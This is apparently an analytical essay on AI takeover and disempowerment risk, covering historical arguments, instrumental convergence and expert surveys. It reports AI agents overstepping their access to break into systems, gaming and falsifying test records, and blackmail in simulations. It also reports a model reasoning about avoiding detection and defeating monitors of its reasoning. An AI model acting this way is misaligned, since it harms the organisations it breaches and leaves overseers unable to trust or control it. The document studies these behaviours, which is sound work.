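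Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which the loss of influence feeds on itself but, in his view, none in which people's reactions slow it down. Historically, people who are losing something organize, strike and vote. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička even thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a crisis, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI exists, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

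Jedlička's criticism that the scenario unfolds too smoothly is fair. Most Americans already want AI companies to meet safety standards, so they would be unlikely to give up their jobs and influence without resisting. But Jedlička shows only that people would probably resist, not that they would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect people and firms that hold back to lose out to those that don't, and they warn that a government with AI surveillance could stop protests before they start.

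The remaining disagreement is about when to act. Davidson thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because a slow problem gives people time to understand it, and they will have better AI to help them by then. He would work first on preventing a sudden seizure of power, which would not give people that time. But waiting is risky because people would have to respond by voting, striking, refusing orders or doing the work themselves, and according to the argument, people will gradually lose these powers. The hospital has the same problem on a small scale, because the best time to practise with paper charts is while some staff still remember how to use them.

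Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to support human work, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries would gain by evading them. Their most practical proposal is to measure the problem. A hospital can test its dependence on its record system by switching it off for an afternoon. A country can't test its economy that way, but it could track how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money AI spends without supervision, and whether elections still change what governments do.

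## The view that machines could literally take control

Some researchers think that the popular fear is broadly right about the outcome but that films are wrong about the cause, because a machine wouldn't have to hate people or resent serving them to take control. Their scenario differs from gradual disempowerment because the machines in it actively work against what people want.

### Turing skips a step

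Alan Turing gave an early version of this view in 1951 in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He expected intellectuals to oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs. He then said, without alarm, that such machines would soon outstrip people, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* quotes him as calling the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and almost certain to happen within a thousand years if it happened at all.

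Turing gave reasons to think that machines would surpass people, but he didn't explain why they would then take control. In another radio talk that year, he imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, and he thought people would still feel humbled. Anyone predicting a takeover also had to explain what the machines would do with their abilities and why people couldn't stop them.

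### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), discussed this possibility in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. *Science* published it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener began by rejecting the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. People who believed this also tended to think they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener's counterexample was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which could beat Samuel after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

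Wiener thought that people could lose control of a machine simply by reacting too slowly, as a driver with working brakes may see a wall and still hit it. With a fast machine, they might not even notice the danger in time, so an off switch would be of little use. He compared people in this position to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they can't feel where their limbs are.

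Wiener also worried that machines would pursue the purpose people gave them instead of the one people intended. In the story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. In one of Wiener's own examples, a bottle factory run on a program for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine that had learned strategy from war games might win on points and destroy the country it was defending. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, Wiener had made the same point in 1949, in an article that the New York Times requested but never printed.

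Wiener also compared machines to slaves. Owners want slaves who are both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together, and Wiener supposed that many enslaved Greek philosophers had ended up directing their Roman masters. This comparison is much less convincing, because a slave has wishes of his own, which he had before anyone enslaved him, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would have any.

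Samuel replied in Science that September. He insisted that a machine is not a genie and has no will, according to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer supplied. He wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion.

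Samuel was right that his program had no will, and this is a good answer to Wiener's comparison with slavery, but it doesn't answer his other arguments. The bottle factory has no will either, and it causes trouble by doing exactly what its owner asked. A machine without a will can also act too fast for people to correct it.

Samuel's mention of subsidiary intentions even supports Wiener's argument. If an instruction to win can produce lesser aims that the programmer never considered, the programmer can know the instruction without knowing what the machine will do.

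Samuel's description of programming is also out of date, because nobody writes the rules a modern language model follows. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well, then test the model to find out what it does.

Wiener was at least premature. In 1981 drafts of a commentary on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel called Wiener's later views an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and said that events had largely failed to justify them. That was a reasonable verdict at the time. But Samuel also noted that Wiener had been relaxed about machines in the early 1950s because he thought they would always be far inferior to the brain, and that the gap was closing quickly. Samuel stayed relaxed anyway, presumably because he still thought a machine without a will could not be a threat.

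Wiener didn't think a takeover was inevitable. He told U.S. News & World Report, in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand, but that the danger came from "intellectual laziness", which people can presumably overcome.

### From fetching coffee to seeking power

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Steve Omohundro supplied a step missing from Turing's account. He argued that a capable agent, whatever its goal, will usually do better if it keeps running, stops anyone from changing that goal, improves its own abilities and acquires more resources. These are called instrumental goals. Omohundro's chess robot, which kills the person trying to unplug it, protects itself only because it can't play chess when it is off.

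Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose the robot gets 100 points for delivering the coffee, and there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 99 if it leaves the switch alone, and 100 if it can disable the switch without losing points. A robot that only maximizes its points will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

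This applies only to fairly capable agents, not to ordinary coffee machines. The robot has to be able to work out that it can't deliver the coffee if it is switched off, and it needs some way to interfere with the switch.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the argument more general in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so an extremely intelligent machine might have no final goal except making paperclips. Machines with very different final goals would still tend to share instrumental goals. Control over factories and mines, for example, would help a machine equally whether its final goal was to make paperclips or to cure cancer.

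In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the argument that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. In a simple case, an agent can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose later among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favorite, there is a 75% chance that it will prefer to stay on. If staying on leaves 99 outcomes open, the chance is 99%. But the theorem applies to agents that choose perfectly and have goals picked at random. Engineers don't pick goals at random, and Turner has warned against using the theorem to predict what trained systems will do.

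A machine that seeks power would conflict with people only if its goals differed from theirs. Russell expects conflict because people leave things out when they specify a goal. He has pointed out that a machine that optimizes only some of the things people care about will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose Wiener's bottle factory shares 100 units of water with a town and can turn each unit into a bottle. A machine that maximizes only the number of bottles will leave the town with no water. If the townspeople then try to change its instructions, they become an obstacle to its goal, because it would make fewer bottles under the new instructions.

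*TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, credits I. J. Good with a further warning that a machine able to improve itself might do so repeatedly and very quickly, until people lost control. Fast improvement would leave less time to notice and correct a bad goal. The argument doesn't depend on speed, though, because a machine that improved slowly could also become hard to stop if enough people relied on it.

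The argument can fail at several points. Real systems may not pursue any goal consistently enough for it to apply. Interfering with its off switch may be riskier for a machine than leaving it alone, since people who catch it will shut it down. The machine also has to be able to win the conflict, because if it is too weak, people will repair its bad goal like any other fault.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

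Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest current version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Earlier writers mostly imagined somebody specifying the wrong goal. Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that engineers don't write goals into modern AI, but train it by rewarding behaviour that scores well. Many different motives could produce the same good behaviour during training.

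Their main analogy is with evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes. Sweet food supplied energy, so people who liked it did better. But people ended up wanting the sweetness itself, and once they knew enough chemistry they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Hardly anyone could have predicted this by studying early humans. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might end up wanting something that accompanied helpfulness in training, and might find a way to get it without helping anybody.

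Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI of this kind would kill everyone, because it would have other uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, and a reason to stop people from building a rival. They don't claim to know how it would win, but they argue that anyone can safely predict losing to the best chess computer without predicting its moves. They also think people would get only one attempt, because methods that worked on weaker AI might fail for the first time on an AI strong enough to take over, and then nobody could try again.

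The argument that training can produce motives nobody intended is convincing. It is much less clear that those motives would include no concern for people. Engineers, unlike evolution, can look inside what they are making and correct mistakes, though not very well. Evolution didn't fail completely either, since most parents still love their children. An AI with even a modest concern for people might let them live, though perhaps not stay in charge.

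The comparison with chess also leaves out the starting position. Chess players start with equal forces, but in a conflict with a machine, people would start with control of the power stations, factories and armies. A superintelligent machine might still win, as a grandmaster can beat a beginner after giving up a queen. Nobody knows how large a disadvantage it could overcome.

### Whether machines would want to rule

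Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, which is different from wanting something. He argues that humans combine reason with an urge to dominate rivals because natural selection gave them both, but that nobody has to build that urge into a machine.

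Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar argument in Scientific American in September 2019. They compared intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. They were more worried about people using AI as a weapon and about AI disrupting work.

This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that intelligence automatically brings ambition, as Kevin Warwick seemed to, but not to Bostrom, who also thought that intelligence and goals were independent. Whitby and Oliver asked in 2000 why robots would seek power, and Bostrom and Omohundro answer that power is useful. To refute them, Pinker, LeCun and Zador would need to show that power isn't useful enough for machines to seek it, or that engineers can easily stop them from doing so.

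Russell had described a coffee-delivery robot that disables its off switch without hatred, emotion or any built-in desire for power. In a public exchange on Facebook after the article appeared, LeCun replied that only a very foolish engineer would build such a robot without safeguards, and that engineers could add new ones whenever it misbehaved unexpectedly. He also said that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee.

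A safeguard can work. If the coffee robot loses two points for tampering with its switch, its expected score is 98 if it tampers and 99 if it doesn't, so it leaves the switch alone. But this penalty covers only one way to avoid being switched off. The robot could also take a route where it meets nobody, or persuade its owner that the switch is broken. Someone has to anticipate each possibility, or notice it in time to add another penalty. LeCun's approach is therefore sensible for machines that people can still correct, but it becomes less safe as machines get better at finding ways around the penalties.

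Russell preferred machines that are unsure what people want, an idea he developed with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others and explained in *Human Compatible* (2019). Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth minus 10. If it acts without waiting for her, the average result is 2 points. If it waits and lets her switch it off when the action is bad, the average is 6, so it has a reason to leave the switch working. It loses that reason if it becomes certain that the action is good. The reason also weakens if the owner makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, waiting averages 2 points, the same as acting.

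Russell thinks that machines with fixed goals tend to resist people, but that not every intelligent machine must. He thinks engineers should build machines without fixed goals.

Pinker also thought that stories like Wiener's, in which goals go wrong by accident, are self-refuting. They require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but can't understand what people meant. He expected engineers to be careful, as they had been with other technology, and pointed out that death rates from accidents at work, at home and on the roads had fallen by more than 95% since their peaks early in the twentieth century.

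Pinker is right that a superintelligent machine would understand its instructions, but it could understand what people want without wanting it too. A man who sells fake medicine knows that his customers hope to get better. A machine trained in the wrong way might likewise know what its makers intended and do something else.

### What OpenAI's agents were after

Since Pinker wrote, companies have found AI systems doing what he doubted they would. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluator METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, study the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged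 more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to trick the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Much of this effort was pointless, because they were trying to fool a check that OpenAI had never set up.

The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and most took part anyway. Pinker had thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would not do this. He had also remarked that no AI program had made a move toward taking over the lab. By the end of the week the researchers studied, agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says they compromised more of its systems afterwards.

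Wiener's worry about speed also looks reasonable. More than 50 agents were exchanging messages within a few hours of the first one. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on other AI agents to read it, though they considered those agents often unreliable. People did intervene when Hugging Face locked the attackers out on 13 July, but they took weeks to understand what the agents had been doing.

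Little of this suggests that the agents wanted power for its own sake. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its task, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. Some agents that lost their access just noted the loss and waited. Others deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and some ended their runs to do so. An agent with a strong survival instinct would be unlikely to do that, so LeCun and Zador seem to have been right about instincts.

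Omohundro's argument also fits what happened. The agents sought access, computing resources and allies because these would help them pass a test. But they were less single-minded than his chess robot. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers", and describe one agent that refused because it judged the attack malicious.

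The researchers found that about 7% of the agents whose records they examined had falsified parts of those records. The falsifications they saw were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than plotting against their makers. Greenblatt (2026) writes in his summary of the findings that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The investigation couldn't determine what the agents would have done with lasting power. OpenAI set the dates the researchers could cover, and the questions they agreed on with the company did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A large share of the agents also stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down, so nobody saw whether they would have given up their access after passing the test.

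### Claude's persistence and Gemini's restraint

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the models exploited software flaws, submitted forms and got around restrictions on data. Anthropic said the effects were minimal. It considered these cases less severe than the ones it had described in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations.

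Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic calls most of the behaviour persistence. When a model couldn't finish a task as instructed, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. For example, one model met an error in a university's online analysis tool and exploited a flaw in the university's server to complete its calculations. This was unauthorised, but the purpose was apparently to get the answer, and the model gained no lasting control over anything.

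In the most notorious case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, which the police marked as spam. The model had been working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and Anthropic thinks it was making up sample text, not trying to deceive anyone. If that is right, the tip is evidence that AI can do harm by mistake, but not that it has instrumental goals.

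The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is removing or repairing training environments that rewarded models for working around restrictions. Anthropic wanted models to finish their tasks within the rules. This mismatch between what it wanted and what it rewarded is Wiener's problem with the bottle factory, but in this case people noticed it and could correct it.

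In at least one case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon model seems to have held back from hijacking a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the safety report that Google published in October 2026, quotes the model's reasoning that it must not do this because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper."

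Argon was much more likely than earlier models to recognize that it was being tested, though Mowshowitz thinks the evidence is mixed on how much this affected the results. It could also often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it had a motive to, but this made it worse at hard tasks. A model that behaves well to avoid bad publicity might behave differently if it thought nobody would find out.

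Bostrom had predicted something similar, warning that an AI might cooperate while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong enough to win. He called this the treacherous turn. The warning is logical but hard to test, because bad behaviour would confirm it while good behaviour would be only weak evidence against it. To get around this, researchers would need either tests that a model doesn't recognize or reliable ways to examine its motives directly.

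### Completing tasks or seeking power

Jerry Kaplan's view that OpenAI's agents were just finishing their task has a good deal of support. In a progress report from June, before the break-in, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to have completed them. But METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Similarly, Anthropic had seen its Claude Mythos Preview model misbehave to complete difficult tasks, but did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals.

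Models have behaved more alarmingly in artificial scenarios. In Anthropic's simulations, models from several companies have committed blackmail and corporate espionage. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog also describes models pursuing their own motivations against a user's instructions, such as by protecting another model or manipulating a human coworker.

Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the blackmail to internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and that the company says it has eliminated the behaviour from newer models. If that explanation is right, Claude was imitating the machines that people fear. Such threats are still a problem for the people who receive them, but this cause is different from the one Omohundro described, and companies may be able to remove it by training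 models on better examples.

A model that learns to cheat on some tasks may also begin to misbehave in more serious ways elsewhere. In an Anthropic experiment described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. As they expected, it learned to cheat. It also began to consider harmful goals and to pretend that it was following safety rules, although nobody had trained it to deceive.

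Omohundro claimed only that machines would seek power because it helps them complete their tasks. Saying that the agents were only completing tasks therefore doesn't refute the fear, though people often treat it as a refutation. It is reassuring mainly when the task is small. As LeCun said, the coffee robot stops needing to protect itself when the coffee arrives. Similarly, an agent trying to pass a test needs other people's computers for only a few days. But an agent told to keep a company profitable would never finish, so more money, more access and fewer interruptions would stay useful to it for as long as it ran.

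## How far researchers disagree, and on what

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at practically zero. Most AI researchers are somewhere in between, but surveys have given very different impressions of where, mainly because their questions differed.

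### Etzioni's poll

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them (41%) replied. None expected it within ten years, six expected it in ten to 25 years, 54 thought it would take more than 25 years, and 20 said it would never happen. Etzioni's article about the poll had the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

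In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked about a threat. They complained that he treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so counted everyone who gave a later date as unworried. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was very worried. By the same logic, they wrote, people should ignore climate change. They added that Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

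Nick Bostrom surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Those outcomes include some much milder than extinction. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that these researchers gave an average probability of 8% to an existential catastrophe and 40% to an outcome that was good on balance.

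Dafoe and Russell made the stronger argument in this exchange. Etzioni apologized for quoting a fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he didn't explain how a predicted date could show that superintelligence was safe. His poll was reasonable evidence that specialists in 2016 thought superintelligence was far off, which bears on whether the fear was premature.

### A median of 5%

In October 2023, Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues sent a survey to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. They asked respondents to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a median of 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", with 38% of respondents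 giving it at least 10%. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them also saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one.

Each respondent also got one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% for the question about advances in AI generally, 5% for the one about advances in the next hundred years, and 10% for the one about people being unable to control AI. Losing control is only one of the ways advances in AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each question, so no individual was inconsistent, but the wording alone may have doubled the median. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the same risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers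 asked the question.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects other researchers' objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them were written from a doomer's perspective. Some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at everything, which not every researcher believes. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that Grace had left out the conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that busy senior researchers were less likely to reply. Other critics pointed to funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on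 the dangers of AI.

Grace replies in *FAQ* that the 5% median can't be explained by worried researchers choosing to take part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of the people who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge of bias in who took part. Mitchell's suspicion about seniority matters less because senior and junior researchers gave similar estimates. Dietterich also objected that most respondents were guessing and that nobody asked them for their reasons. Grace largely accepts this, and says the numbers are rough estimates that should lead to more careful analysis.

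In the survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. About 11% said almost entirely and 44% said to a large extent. So more than half attributed the concerns largely to misunderstandings, even though the survey's typical respondent saw a one-in-twenty chance of something like extinction. A researcher could consistently believe both if she thinks people fear a robot that hates them but ought to fear one that has the wrong goal. The public's fear would then be fitting, even though people have it for a bad reason.

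### What worries researchers most

A survey by a team at University College London (UCL) produced a very different result. In June and July 2024 the team invited 99,516 people who had recently published papers on AI to take part, and analysed 4,260 responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers to an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

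The 3.4% for existential risk partly reflects how the team sorted the answers. They used 51 categories, with separate ones for worries about "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Adding all three gives 8.4%, about the same as misinformation, though the true figure may be lower because one answer could fall into as many as three categories. Worries about dependence are also spread across categories, with overuse, uncritical use and the loss of skills adding up to as much as 8.6%. But however one sorts the answers, worries about how people use AI remain much more common, since nearly a quarter of them mentioned some form of misuse or overuse.

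The UCL survey's response rate was also lower than the 7.6% that O'Donovan and colleagues report, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed responses from about 4% of the people they invited, compared with 15% for Grace's survey.

Both surveys can still be right, because Grace asked for a probability and the UCL team asked for a priority. A hundred homeowners might each think there is a 5% chance that their house will burn down one day. If somebody asked what worried them most about the house, perhaps three would say fire, and the others would mention the roof, the damp or the mortgage.

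Grace's own survey supports this explanation, because it also included a question about concern, like UCL's, and the answers were similar. About 86% of respondents thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest figure for any of the 11 scenarios. A scenario in which AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce people's role in making decisions ranked near the bottom.

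The two results are still a little hard to reconcile. Somebody who firmly believed in a 5% chance of extinction would probably not name misinformation as her biggest worry. Many researchers may hold the belief loosely, like the American voters who call extinction likely but vote on the cost of living. Or they may worry most about what they see at work. The UCL survey is therefore a reason to doubt how seriously researchers take their 5% estimate, but it doesn't show that they think the risk is zero.

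A UCL survey of researchers suggests that they and the public disagree more about AI's benefits than about its harms. The UCL team gave researchers a list of possible harms from an earlier survey of the British public. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public.

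### Surveys from 2026

Grace and the UCL team both did their surveys before companies had AI agents that could break into other companies. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of experts how likely AI is to directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population by 2100. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Two experts who agree about how dangerous a given machine would be could therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of five, only because they expect the machine at different times.

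The panel also includes members of the public, who were less worried than the experts about smaller disasters. The experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while the public gave it 35%. Yet the experts were also more hopeful about AI in general. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, a month earlier, 57.5% of them had expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. If the public's fear were mostly an exaggeration that knowledge corrects, the experts should have given the lower estimate of a disaster.

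In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published on AI. According to Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and only 8% found it not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect to be good. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The sample is small, the researchers answered a few weeks after the September warnings, and respondents could call a risk plausible without thinking it likely. Still, the results make it hard to say that only a fringe of the field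 is worried.

### Eight weeks of argument

Surveys show that researchers disagree but not why. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out by bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study. The institute recruited the worried participants, all specialists, through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were specialists. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

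Participants who were worried about AI and participants who were sceptical of the risk estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median estimate among the worried started at 25% and ended at 20%, while the sceptics' median started at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The discussions between them caused little of even this small change. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun paying more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4.

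Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the disagreement did not come from misunderstanding, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. They then looked for "cruxes", questions that events will answer by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's mind. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

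Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and thinks a piece of alarming news is 20% likely. If the news comes, his estimate rises to 3.4%; if it doesn't, it falls to 0.4%. By their measure, whether the news comes is quite an informative question for him, but even the bad news leaves his estimate far below 25%.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction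 of many large mammals after people arrived on most continents. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world.

The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. The disagreement was also mostly between forecasters and specialists, who may differ in their habits of thought as much as in what they know about AI. OpenAI's agents have since attacked a real company, which is some of the evidence the sceptics asked for, so it would be well worth asking the same 22 people again.

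### Tools and agents

Severin Field, a researcher on a fellowship in Cambridge, offers a different explanation: many sceptics don't know the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, mostly authors from a major conference, and 111 took part. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, and their answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn the machines off. People in the other cluster expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

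Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" fairly well or better. It is the usual name for Omohundro and Bostrom's claim about instrumental goals. (Field's summary mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term.) People who knew such terms were less sceptical. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

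Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than from disagreement with it. Causation is at least as likely to run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the statement that risks are overstated was also weak, at 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Field also gave participants a short passage to read, either a warning about technology or an ordinary news story about AI, and their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in Rosenberg's study worked for 80 hours, could explain the arguments for worry, and didn't change their minds either.

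Field's comparison of professions needs even more caution. Safety researchers disagreed much more strongly than other respondents with the claim that people can always turn AI off, but there were at most ten of them, and most came from the same fellowship as Field. His finding that the whole sample was divided is more solid. About 42% agreed that human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% agreed with both, which means that many experts don't fit neatly into either camp.

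### Where they part

The people in this dispute disagree about five questions, and somebody can be a sceptic on one and worried on another.

| Question | Who stands where | What could change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a takeover? | Pinker and Kaplan argue against machines that set out to seize power. Butler and Kulveit's team also include people losing power peacefully. | Nothing a machine does would settle this, because it is partly a choice of definition. Each side has to say which outcome it means. |
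| Would machines seek control? | LeCun, Zador and Pinker doubt it. Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell expect it from capable machines with fixed goals. | Agents outside artificial tests that keep money or access after the task is done, or years of agents giving them up when they think nobody is watching. |
| How soon? | Ng thinks the danger too remote to matter, and Narayanan expects AI's large effects to take decades. Hubinger fears extinction within ten years. | Whether AI can run AI research without people, and whether its mistakes stay small and visible as it improves. |
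| Can people undo their dependence? | Kelly welcomes technology that nobody can remove. Davidson thinks most work on the problem can wait. Weizenbaum and Kulveit's team think waiting makes reversal harder. | Switching important systems off on purpose, every few years, to see whether people cope better or worse. |
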